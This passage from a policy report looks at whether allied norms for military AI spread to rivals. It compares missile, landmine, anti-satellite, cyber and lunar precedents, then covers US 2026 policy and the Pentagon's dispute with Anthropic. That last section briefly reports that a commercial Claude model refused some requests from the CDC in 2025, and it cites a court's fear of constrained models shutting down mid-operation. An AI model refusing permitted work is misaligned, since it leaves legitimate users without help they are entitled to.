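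Three of the states that voted against the resolution had themselves promised human control in 2022. They may have objected to its scope, to its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to other countries making demands about how they command their arsenals. A state could hold any of these objections without wanting to let software launch a missile. The vote is therefore poor evidence of whether a government accepts the basic norm, and China's failure to support the resolution does not undo what Xi affirmed in Lima.

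China's own interest, more than the allies' example, explains most of its promise in the Lima statement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, and a machine that could launch nuclear weapons without an order would take away the leadership's most important military decision. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it is thought to have kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles, which gives people plenty of time to decide. It probably had no plan to hand the decision to software, so the promise required little change. The US Defense Department believes that China is now moving towards launching a counterstrike on warning of an attack, which would make AI more useful for assessing warnings, but the Lima statement does not cover that use.

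Allied diplomacy probably explains why China publicly endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions, and why it did so when it did. Three allied governments had already made the promise, one of them had asked China to match it, and the American and Chinese presidents had a short sentence they could adapt. Without that diplomacy, China might have kept the same practice and said nothing. The public promise would make it more awkward for a future Chinese government to automate the launch decision, and it gives American planners slightly less reason to fear that China has done so.

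China refused the rule in a summit text with 61 supporters but accepted a narrower version directly from the United States, as advocates of bilateral deals would have predicted. Supporters of starting with allies can fairly point out that they never expected rivals to act against their interests, only to accept a rule that suited them, which China did. The allied norm would deserve more of the credit if China had given up something it wanted to keep, such as an automated step in its warning system, but nobody outside China has reported that it did.

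### Similar words before the Declaration

China's position paper on military AI, which it submitted to the CCW's review conference in December 2021, reads in places like an allied text.

| Subject | China's 2021 paper | Allied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Weapons and how armies use them should comply with humanitarian law | NATO and the Declaration ask for compliance with international law |
| Responsibility | People bear ultimate responsibility, and states should establish accountability | NATO asks for "clear human responsibility" |
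| Stopping a system | People should be able to halt a weapon at any time | NATO requires the ability to disengage or deactivate; the final Declaration asks for "appropriate safeguards" |
| Training | Armed forces should train operators | The Declaration extends training to those who approve the use of AI |
| Military advantage | States should not seek absolute military advantage | No counterpart |

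China's wording on stopping a weapon is stricter than the final Declaration's. It came fourteen months before the first version of the Declaration and the Hague summit, so China cannot have taken the language from either. Most of what the Declaration shares with China's 2025 submission to the UN was already in China's position in 2021, so it does not show that the norm has spread.

The dates do not rule out influence altogether. The Pentagon published its principles in February 2020 and NATO followed two months before China's paper, so Chinese officials could have read both. They also had non-American sources, such as the CCW's 2019 principles on humanitarian law and human responsibility, and the principles for "responsible" AI in civilian life that a Chinese government expert committee issued the same year. Ideas common to all these sources could explain why the Chinese and allied texts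 are similar.

Borrowing would be easier to recognise if China adopted details that appear in allied texts but not in its own earlier paper. These include testing a system separately for each "explicit, well-defined" use, training people to resist automation bias, and letting auditors examine a system's data and design. If the Chinese military began to publish rules like these, the case that allied norms had spread to China would be much stronger. So far, Chinese diplomats have mostly repeated the general points from 2021.

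Governments can also use the same words to mean different things. In 2022 China proposed that states ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon would have to be lethal, act with no human involvement throughout its mission, be impossible to stop, attack indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A government can support human control in this sense and still field drones that choose their own targets, as long as someone can switch them off.

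### What outsiders can see of the two armed forces

Chinese doctrine treats AI as central to future war. The government's 2019 defence white paper described warfare as moving towards "intelligentization", two years before NATO adopted its principles. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the military displayed robotic vehicles, uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones. All of this is compatible with careful testing and human responsibility, since the United States and its allies are buying many of the same kinds of equipment.

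Procurement records offer more detail. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 AI-related contracts from the Chinese military and found purchases for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles, among other uses. Such contracts can show what an army wants to buy, but they seldom cover the subjects of the allied norms, such as how the army tested a product, who may switch it on, and what happens after it makes a mistake.

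Sam Bresnick, also of Georgetown, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts concerned about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. If the Chinese military tightens its testing, these concerns will be the most likely reason. That would fit the version of the restraint game in which an army does better by testing even when its rival does not.

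The lack of visible change is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because secrecy makes it almost as hard to show that China ignored the allied norms as to show that it followed them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the Chinese army has begun to test every use of its AI separately. If it has, outsiders might have had a 20% chance of seeing some sign by now. If it has not, they might have had a 5% chance of seeing a misleading one. With these invented figures, an observer who has seen nothing should lower the estimate only from 50% to about 46%.

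Russia is easier to observe because it is at war and loses equipment. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used AI to search for and select targets. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as dangerous, but its specialists had the hardware to examine. If the description is accurate, Russia has fielded the kind of autonomy that many governments want to restrict, which fits its refusal in Geneva to accept new limits.

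Russia's nuclear forces also raise questions about human control. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew must still act before any missile is launched, but Russia has published little that would let outsiders verify this.

Even a captured weapon provides only some of the evidence needed to judge whether a country follows the norms. Engineers can identify the chips in a drone and perhaps recover its software, but they cannot tell from the wreckage whether an officer had approved the area where it searched for targets, how often it had failed in trials, or whether anyone would be held responsible if it hit civilians.

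## What happened when earlier rules began among allies

Friendly governments have written rules for dangerous technologies before. Five earlier cases concern missile exports, landmines and cluster munitions, anti-satellite tests, state hacking, and the exploration of the Moon. Rivals copied or accepted some of these rules and ignored others, and for the Moon they set up their own programme. The rules on state hacking are a useful comparison because they came out of talks that included Russia and China from the start.

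### Missile exports

The G7 countries started the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* describes it as an informal association without a treaty. Members apply common guidelines to a common list of equipment, but each government issues its own export licences. Under the strictest rule, members should almost never sell rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The group has grown from seven members to 35.

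Russia joined the MTCR in 1995 after a bargain with the United States. In 1992 Washington had imposed sanctions on a Russian space agency for agreeing to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. A year later Moscow agreed to withhold the technology and follow the MTCR's guidelines. In return, Washington let Russia launch commercial satellites and take part in its space station programme, when the Russian space industry badly needed the money.

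China never joined the MTCR, but it copied the regime's rules. In November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, which it defined using the MTCR's figures for payload and range. Its export regulations of August 2002 mirrored the MTCR's guidelines and list of controlled items, according to DIIS, a Danish research institute. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs acknowledges in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) that China "borrowed" both. Nobody has found similar borrowing from an allied text in Chinese rules on military AI.

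Sanctions again explain much of this. When China made its promise in 2000, the United States waived penalties on Chinese organisations for earlier missile sales and said it would resume considering licences to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* notes that Israel and some other states pledged to Washington to follow the guidelines, which exempts them from possible US sanctions.

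In October 2004 the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime decided against admitting China. A US official said this was because China did not meet their standards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. Supporters had argued in the association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that admission would reinforce recent improvements in Chinese export controls and prevent backsliding. A year later the members avoided the question, which SpaceNews took as a sign that China had only a remote chance of joining. The application is still formally under review.

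Excluding China may have reduced the members' influence somewhat, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar club for nuclear exports, suggests that membership would not have settled the matter. That group admitted China in 2004, which NTI saw as evidence of China's willingness to help stop nuclear proliferation. China then built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement from before it joined allowed them. The United States was still penalising Chinese companies in 2023 and 2024 for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. Although China had adopted the allied rules almost word for word, the two countries still disagreed about whether it followed them.

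### Landmines and cluster munitions

Canada, Norway, Austria and other like-minded states led the campaign for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. A similar group wrote the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Neither group was a military alliance. More than 160 states have joined the Mine Ban Treaty and more than 110 have joined the cluster munitions convention, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have stayed out of both.

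The Mine Ban Treaty's clearest effects are on stockpiles and trade. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and open trade in antipersonnel mines has almost disappeared. The treaty does not account for all of this change, since the United States had suspended its own exports in 1992, five years earlier. The United States maintained that suspension for three decades without joining the treaty, then agreed in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine.

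Effects on use are harder to isolate. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. By 2024 the figure had risen to about 17. Clearance work and the end of several wars explain part of the fall, and civil wars in Syria and Myanmar explain much of the rise. No party to the cluster munitions treaty is known to have used these weapons since it took effect in 2010. But Russia and the United States, which are outside the treaty, have not held back in Ukraine. Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions widely there, and the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023.

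Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and said that the threat it posed had changed their needs. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the Mine Ban Treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

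The five governments still held the same view of what mines do to civilians. In the earlier game of restraint, an army did worst when it restrained itself and its rival did not. That outcome was remote for a country that expected no invasion, and such a country lost little by giving up mines. After 2022 the Estonian and Finnish governments saw it as quite possible. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so the danger did not make withdrawal inevitable. But the norm proved weakest among the states most exposed to a rival that had never accepted it.

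### Tests that destroy satellites

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests and said it wanted this to become an international norm (Kimball, 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*). Such a test fires a missile from the Earth's surface or an aircraft into a satellite. Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules.

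The pledge resulted from a change in American tactics. For years Russia and China had proposed a treaty against weapons in space, and the United States had opposed it without offering an alternative. Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how Washington and its allies stopped arguing about which objects count as weapons and began to judge behaviour instead. A missile strike is hard to mistake, while a satellite with a robotic arm could be there to repair its neighbour or to disable it.

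Allies and close partners joined first. Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) lists Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea, in that order. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. According to Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated), 38 countries, including the United States, had made the pledge by November 2024. That is about 20% of UN members, compared with the roughly 80% that voted for the resolution.

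Of the four countries that have run such tests, only the United States has made the pledge. Russia promotes its own pledge, dating from 2004, not to be the first to place weapons in space. That pledge had 37 adherents by October 2025, and Russia's military allies renewed it in November 2026 and urged others to join. The two pledges have almost the same number of supporters, and each would restrict the opposing side most.

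No country appears to have carried out a destructive test of this kind since Russia's in November 2021. The pledge may have helped, but such tests were already rare. Four took place between the start of 2007 and April 2022, or about one every four years: China's in 2007, an American one in 2008, India's in 2019 and Russia's in 2021. If tests occurred at random at that rate, there would still be about a 30% chance of none in the four years and seven months since the pledge. There were also no tests in the eleven years between the American and Indian ones, before any pledge existed.

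Self-interest is another possible explanation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* points out that the debris endangers the satellites of the tester and its friends, that everyone knows who conducted the test, and that a state can prove the same technology by intercepting a missile. The United States gave up especially little. It had no declared plan to field a dedicated weapon of this type, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), and the wording of its pledge allows it to develop one. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* adds that even using such a weapon in war would not break the pledge.

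Military competition in orbit has meanwhile continued in forms that the pledge does not cover. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reported that the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it operates weapons in orbit. In early December the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* describes the dispute as one in which each side offers binding rules only where it would lose little. That interpretation fits the record well, and it implies that a norm can hold and still leave the rivalry largely unchanged.

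### Hacking by states

Russia first raised cyber security at the UN in 1998. A group of government experts began work on it in 2004 but failed, which RUSI's *UN Norms* attributes to American opposition. A later group agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. For example, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure and should respond to requests for help during an attack. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus that December, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. The UN OEWG, a working group open to all members, reaffirmed them in 2025.

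Every state signed up to these norms, which makes this the most successful of the five cases by that measure. The norms were less successful at changing conduct. In the same month that the Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence, which they also held responsible for NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to US power, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for a war, which China denied. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) quotes a UN report's warning of a "worrying increase" in covert online influence campaigns by states.

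The norms may have prevented attacks that nobody knows about, and they give victims agreed language for complaints. But *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026) stresses that agreement alone does little and that the effect depends on what governments do with the norms at home. Only 37 states have even published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

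A narrower rule did better for a time. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies. The deal did not cover spying for national security. The leaders of the G20, a group that includes Russia, adopted the same rule two months later. The two rivals thus agreed first and America's allies joined afterwards, the reverse of the order expected under the allied approach.

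FireEye, an American security company, saw break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese fall from dozens a month in 2013 to a handful by mid-2016. But the fall began in 2014, more than a year before the deal. That year the United States indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption in them, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. The threat of sanctions shortly before the summit gave Beijing another reason to agree. By late 2018, with a trade war under way, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds.

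### Two programmes for the Moon

The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a political text on exploring the Moon and other bodies in space, in October 2020. Signatories promise to share scientific data, help astronauts in distress and avoid interfering with one another's operations. Most of this expands on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Russia and China have joined. The disputed parts say that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory, and provide for "safety zones" around each country's activities.

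More than 55 states had signed the Artemis Accords by the end of 2025. Some had a practical incentive. When India signed in June 2023, it also announced plans with NASA to send an Indian astronaut to the International Space Station. The Accords do not promise signatories a place on a mission, but a government that hopes for one has little reason not to sign.

Russia's space chief dismissed the American lunar programme as too centred on the United States. In March 2021 Russia and China agreed to build a research station on the Moon together, and about a dozen other countries have since joined them. The Artemis Accords did not create this division, though it looks like the outcome that critics of allied norms fear. Since 2011 US law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval, so China could not have gained the main benefit of the Accords by signing them. Thailand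 and Senegal have joined both programmes, much as Pakistan and Kenya joined both the A Coruña text and China's AI organisation.

Neither side has a base yet, so nobody can tell whether the Accords have changed what China or Russia does on the Moon. The two sides may still converge on some rules, because both aim to land near the lunar south pole, where one side's rocket could blast dust into the other's equipment.

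### What went with spread

Four conditions help explain the differences: outsiders could see whether a state complied, members had a benefit to grant or withhold, both sides feared an accident, and states gave up little military advantage by complying. The table splits the cyber case in two because the UN norms and the bilateral deal turned out differently.

| Case | Could outsiders see compliance? | Could members reward it? | Did both sides fear accidents? | Was the military cost low? | What rivals did |
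|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports | Partly; whole missiles are easier to spot than parts | Yes, with launch contracts and relief from sanctions | Not much | Fairly; the main loss was sales | Russia joined; China copied the rules but kept them unevenly |
| Mines and cluster munitions | Mostly | Hardly | No | Yes, until invasion became a real fear | Stayed out; Russia uses both |
| Anti-satellite tests | Yes | Hardly | Yes, because of debris | Yes | Voted against the rule, but have not tested since |
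| UN cyber norms | Seldom | Hardly | To some extent | No | Accepted the norms, and by Western accounts broke them |
| US–China hacking deal | Partly | Yes, by holding back sanctions | No | Yes, since it exempted ordinary spying | China agreed, and complied for a time |
| Artemis Accords | Yes | Yes, but US law largely excluded China | To some extent | Yes | Set up their own programme |

Rivals' formal acceptance of a rule is most closely associated with the benefits they were offered. Russia and China took on missile rules, and China accepted the hacking rule, when Washington could lift a penalty or offer a contract. The Artemis Accords show that the benefit has to be available to the rival. Restraint in practice seems to depend more on whether others can see the conduct and how little a state gives up by refraining. Neither Russia nor China accepted the rule on anti-satellite tests, for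 example, but both have so far acted consistently with it. None of these benefits involved persuading a rival that the rule was right, although most norms begin with such persuasion in Finnemore and Sikkink's account.

Five chosen cases cannot prove any of this. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, so five cases leave most combinations untested. The ratings are also subjective, and a condition is easier to see as present when the rater already knows that the norm spread. Other cases would have given a different picture, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from the start and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea was between rivals.

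A simpler explanation fits almost as well: acceptance may depend mostly on the state of relations with the West. In these cases, it was between 1993 and 2015 that Russia and China newly accepted rules Washington wanted, when they were weaker than they are now and wanted more from the West. The anti-satellite pledge and the Artemis Accords came later, and neither country joined them. If relations do matter most, a well-designed rule for military AI might fail in 2026 even though it would have succeeded in 2000.

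### How military AI compares

Military AI scores poorly on visibility, except where outsiders can watch an uncrewed ship or aircraft in action.

It also scores poorly on benefits. China wants advanced chips, and the United States could offer them because it controls many of the best, but they would directly strengthen the armed forces that the rule was meant to restrain. By contrast, the satellite launches that persuaded Russia to join the MTCR brought it income without necessarily improving its weapons. A club built on controlling AI technology would also have difficulty keeping its controls up to date. In 2006 officials told the Arms Control Association that the MTCR's main challenge was keeping pace with the technology's rapid development and spread, and software changes and spreads much faster than rocket engines.

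Fear of accidents is the most favourable of the four, since American and Chinese specialists share it, but it is still fairly abstract. No publicly known clash between major powers has started with an AI failure, whereas debris from China's 2007 anti-satellite test is still in orbit and threatens everyone's satellites.

Military cost varies so much between norms that a single rating would mislead. It helps to take four of them separately.

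| Norm for military AI | Could outsiders see compliance? | Could allies reward it? | Would both sides fear an accident? | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear use | No | Hardly | Strongly | Low |
| Test each use of a system before fielding it | Rarely | A little, if buyers in other countries demand test reports | Moderately | Low in peacetime, higher in a war |
| Limit weapons that choose their own targets | Sometimes, from behaviour or wreckage | Hardly | Moderately | High, above all for armies already fighting with drones |
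| Warn neighbours about uncrewed patrols and explain incidents | Yes | Hardly, but each side gains directly | Strongly | Low |

Rules on patrols and incidents most resemble the pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and they also benefit each side as soon as the other follows them. Limits on autonomous weapons look more like the ban on anti-personnel mines, which several states near Russia have left, showing that states may abandon a rule that restricts their defences when war comes close. If the comparison holds, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons could change the behaviour of many armies without changing the ones that worry its members most.

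### What cyber norms could lend to military AI

Cyber norms are the closest model for military AI norms, because both cover software that governments keep secret, often buy from private companies and can use below the threshold of war. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study from September, examines what negotiators on military AI could learn from cyber norms about convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

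Some of the 11 norms would need little rewriting to cover military AI. One is that states should consider all the relevant information, including the wider context, before they blame another state for a cyber incident. A government could follow the same advice after a foreign drone fired on its patrol boat. Another is that states should report software flaws so that others can repair them. This norm is harder to apply to military AI because, as with NATO's test results, an enemy could exploit what an army disclosed.

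Most of the cyber prohibitions concern what one state does to another, whereas the allied AI texts mostly concern how an army manages its own systems. If a government shuts down a foreign hospital's computers, the victim knows something has happened and has every reason to investigate and complain. A skipped test has no victim until something goes wrong. An AI norm closer to the cyber model would protect a particular target, such as the missile-warning satellites in the earlier example of a US–Chinese deal.

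AI also blurs the boundary between the two fields, since armies can use it to find and exploit flaws in an opponent's networks. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* concludes that the combination does not fit clearly into the UN's existing cyber framework. Military lawyers have already faced a similar problem with cyber weapons, which may change after legal review as their makers adapt them to new targets. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* argues that reviews of such weapons can help lawyers decide when an AI tool that keeps learning needs a new review.

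A directory of contacts may be the easiest earlier measure to copy, and the least ambitious. In 2024 the UN opened a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident, and more than 100 states have named someone. The A Coruña text already encourages each state to designate a focal point for military AI. States could share a list of those people without agreeing on what "responsible" means, and China and the United States both belong to the UN talks that produced the cyber directory. An official contacted about a stray drone might still lie, or might not know what the software had done.

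## Do the norms bind the states that made them?

The United States wrote much of the language in the allied norms on military AI, but since January 2026 its officials have put speed ahead of several practices they once recommended to all states. They still require testing and lawful use, so the change is smaller than some critics suggest. Even so, rivals now have reason to doubt that the United States would follow the norms when they put it at a disadvantage.

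### What Washington changed in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", which roughly means that a system may do things its users did not intend.

Several orders put this into practice. Suppliers must be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and officials must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing models. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth includes testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". The department also wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", so within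 180 days every AI contract had to permit "any lawful use".

The strategy does not repeal or mention the Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020. Because the principles are policy, not statute, the board could presumably waive procedures based on them. The 30-day target also makes it harder to test each use separately. Suppose an army uses one language model for 50 tasks, and a team needs a week to test the model on each. Finishing within 30 days of an update would take about twelve teams working full time, and they would have to repeat the work after each update.

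The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It orders standard test methods and a test range, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. NATO's principles of reliability and governability set largely the same requirements. The memorandum's passage on commanders' accountability concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties and doesn't cover mistaken strikes abroad. The public text refers only to "applicable laws", without naming humanitarian law.

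The memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That rule was close to the promise the United States made with Britain and France in 2022. The new memorandum's public text has no nuclear clause, though a classified annex may contain one. A presidential memorandum also cannot repeal the policy statement that Congress passed in December 2024, which favours human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Still, the United States has withdrawn a public rule on the one subject where China had moved towards the allied position.

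| Subject | Political Declaration, 2023 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to comply with international law | Comply with "applicable laws"; contracts must allow any lawful use |
| Testing | Test within defined uses for as long as a system is in service | Testing is still required, but officials should remove test rules that slow fielding |
| Stopping a system | Have safeguards, such as the ability to disengage it | Keep systems controllable, and prevent suppliers from disabling them |
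| Senior oversight | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Senior reviews remain, but their governing directive is due for revision |
| Public information | Release "appropriate information" on implementation | Publish test methods "where appropriate" |

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 governs what the US military may build more directly than the Declaration does. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". To develop such a weapon, an office must pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review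 "in cases of urgent military need".

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July for updating the directive's definitions but keeping the rest of their structure. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. An update could make the directive stricter, for instance by covering AI agents that pass instructions to weapons, or it could shorten the reviews.

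The Pentagon is preparing to use these weapons in much larger numbers. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

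Congress could set firmer limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association published *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) a month later. A committee vote does not make law, but the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so it could not waive the provision if Congress enacted it.

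### The argument for speed

In GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael, the under secretary whom Hegseth told to set up the board, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." The war in Ukraine partly supports this view. Each side changes its drones and jamming equipment within weeks, so an army that takes a year to approve an update may field a tool that the enemy has already learned to defeat. Delay also leads to deaths if the tool would have protected soldiers.

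Supporters add that existing law is enough, since officers who break it can face trial. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On this view, writing similar limits into a contract mainly gives the supplier a say in what those limits mean. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive the way they can remove a president who makes bad decisions about war.

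The last part of the argument concerns China. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is true, American restraint would produce the worst result in the earlier game, where one army tests and its rival doesn't.

These are serious arguments, but they do not all support testing less. Suppose a tool that stops incoming drones would save ten soldiers a month, and testing it takes three months. Waiting would then mean 30 deaths. If there is a 20% chance that the untested tool has a fault that would kill 100 of its own side before anyone found it, fielding it immediately would mean 20 expected deaths, so the army should not wait. If the chance of a fault is 40%, the expected deaths rise to 40 and the army should test first. Even at 20%, it should test first if testing takes only six weeks, because the delay would then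 mean 15 deaths. By shortening tests, a test range and standard methods, both of which NSPM-11 orders, could serve speed better than waivers.

An army's weapons can endanger its own side. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq mistook a British aircraft and an American one for threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. The calculation also leaves out harm to civilians and the chance that a malfunction starts a fight neither government wanted.

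Human judgment also fails. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends it by drawing on the experience of an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, though the title is also a reminder of how badly it can go wrong. Good tests would compare the errors of people, of machines and of the two together.

The legal argument also has a gap, because humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks but sets no maximum error rate for software and no minimum time for checking a recommendation. "Any lawful use" therefore permits many uses that a careful engineer might advise against. The claim about China is also hard to check because outsiders can see little of its military's testing.

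### Anthropic and the limits in a contract

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, shows what happens when a supplier tries to set limits that governments have left open. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company's terms for military work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

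The company's main argument was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain millions of separate records, then use software to combine them into a profile of each person.

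Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use a wartime production law to compel it to provide the service. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

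| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Main reasoning | The government punished the company for its criticism and had no real basis to expect sabotage | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block authorised uses |
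| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic has no hidden access to Claude once the military has installed it. But Anthropic trains each new version, so it could in principle change the model before delivery. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in Washington, which found the fear of such changes reasonable. Katsas also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In a minor precedent from 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public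 health agency, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. The military version had no safeguard that could cause such refusals.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

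Whatever the court decides, a contract is a poor substitute for a rule between states. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon could also buy from competitors that imposed no such limits. The surveillance restriction protected only Americans, not citizens of US allies. Even the San Francisco judge agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. NSPM-11 has since gone further by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year.

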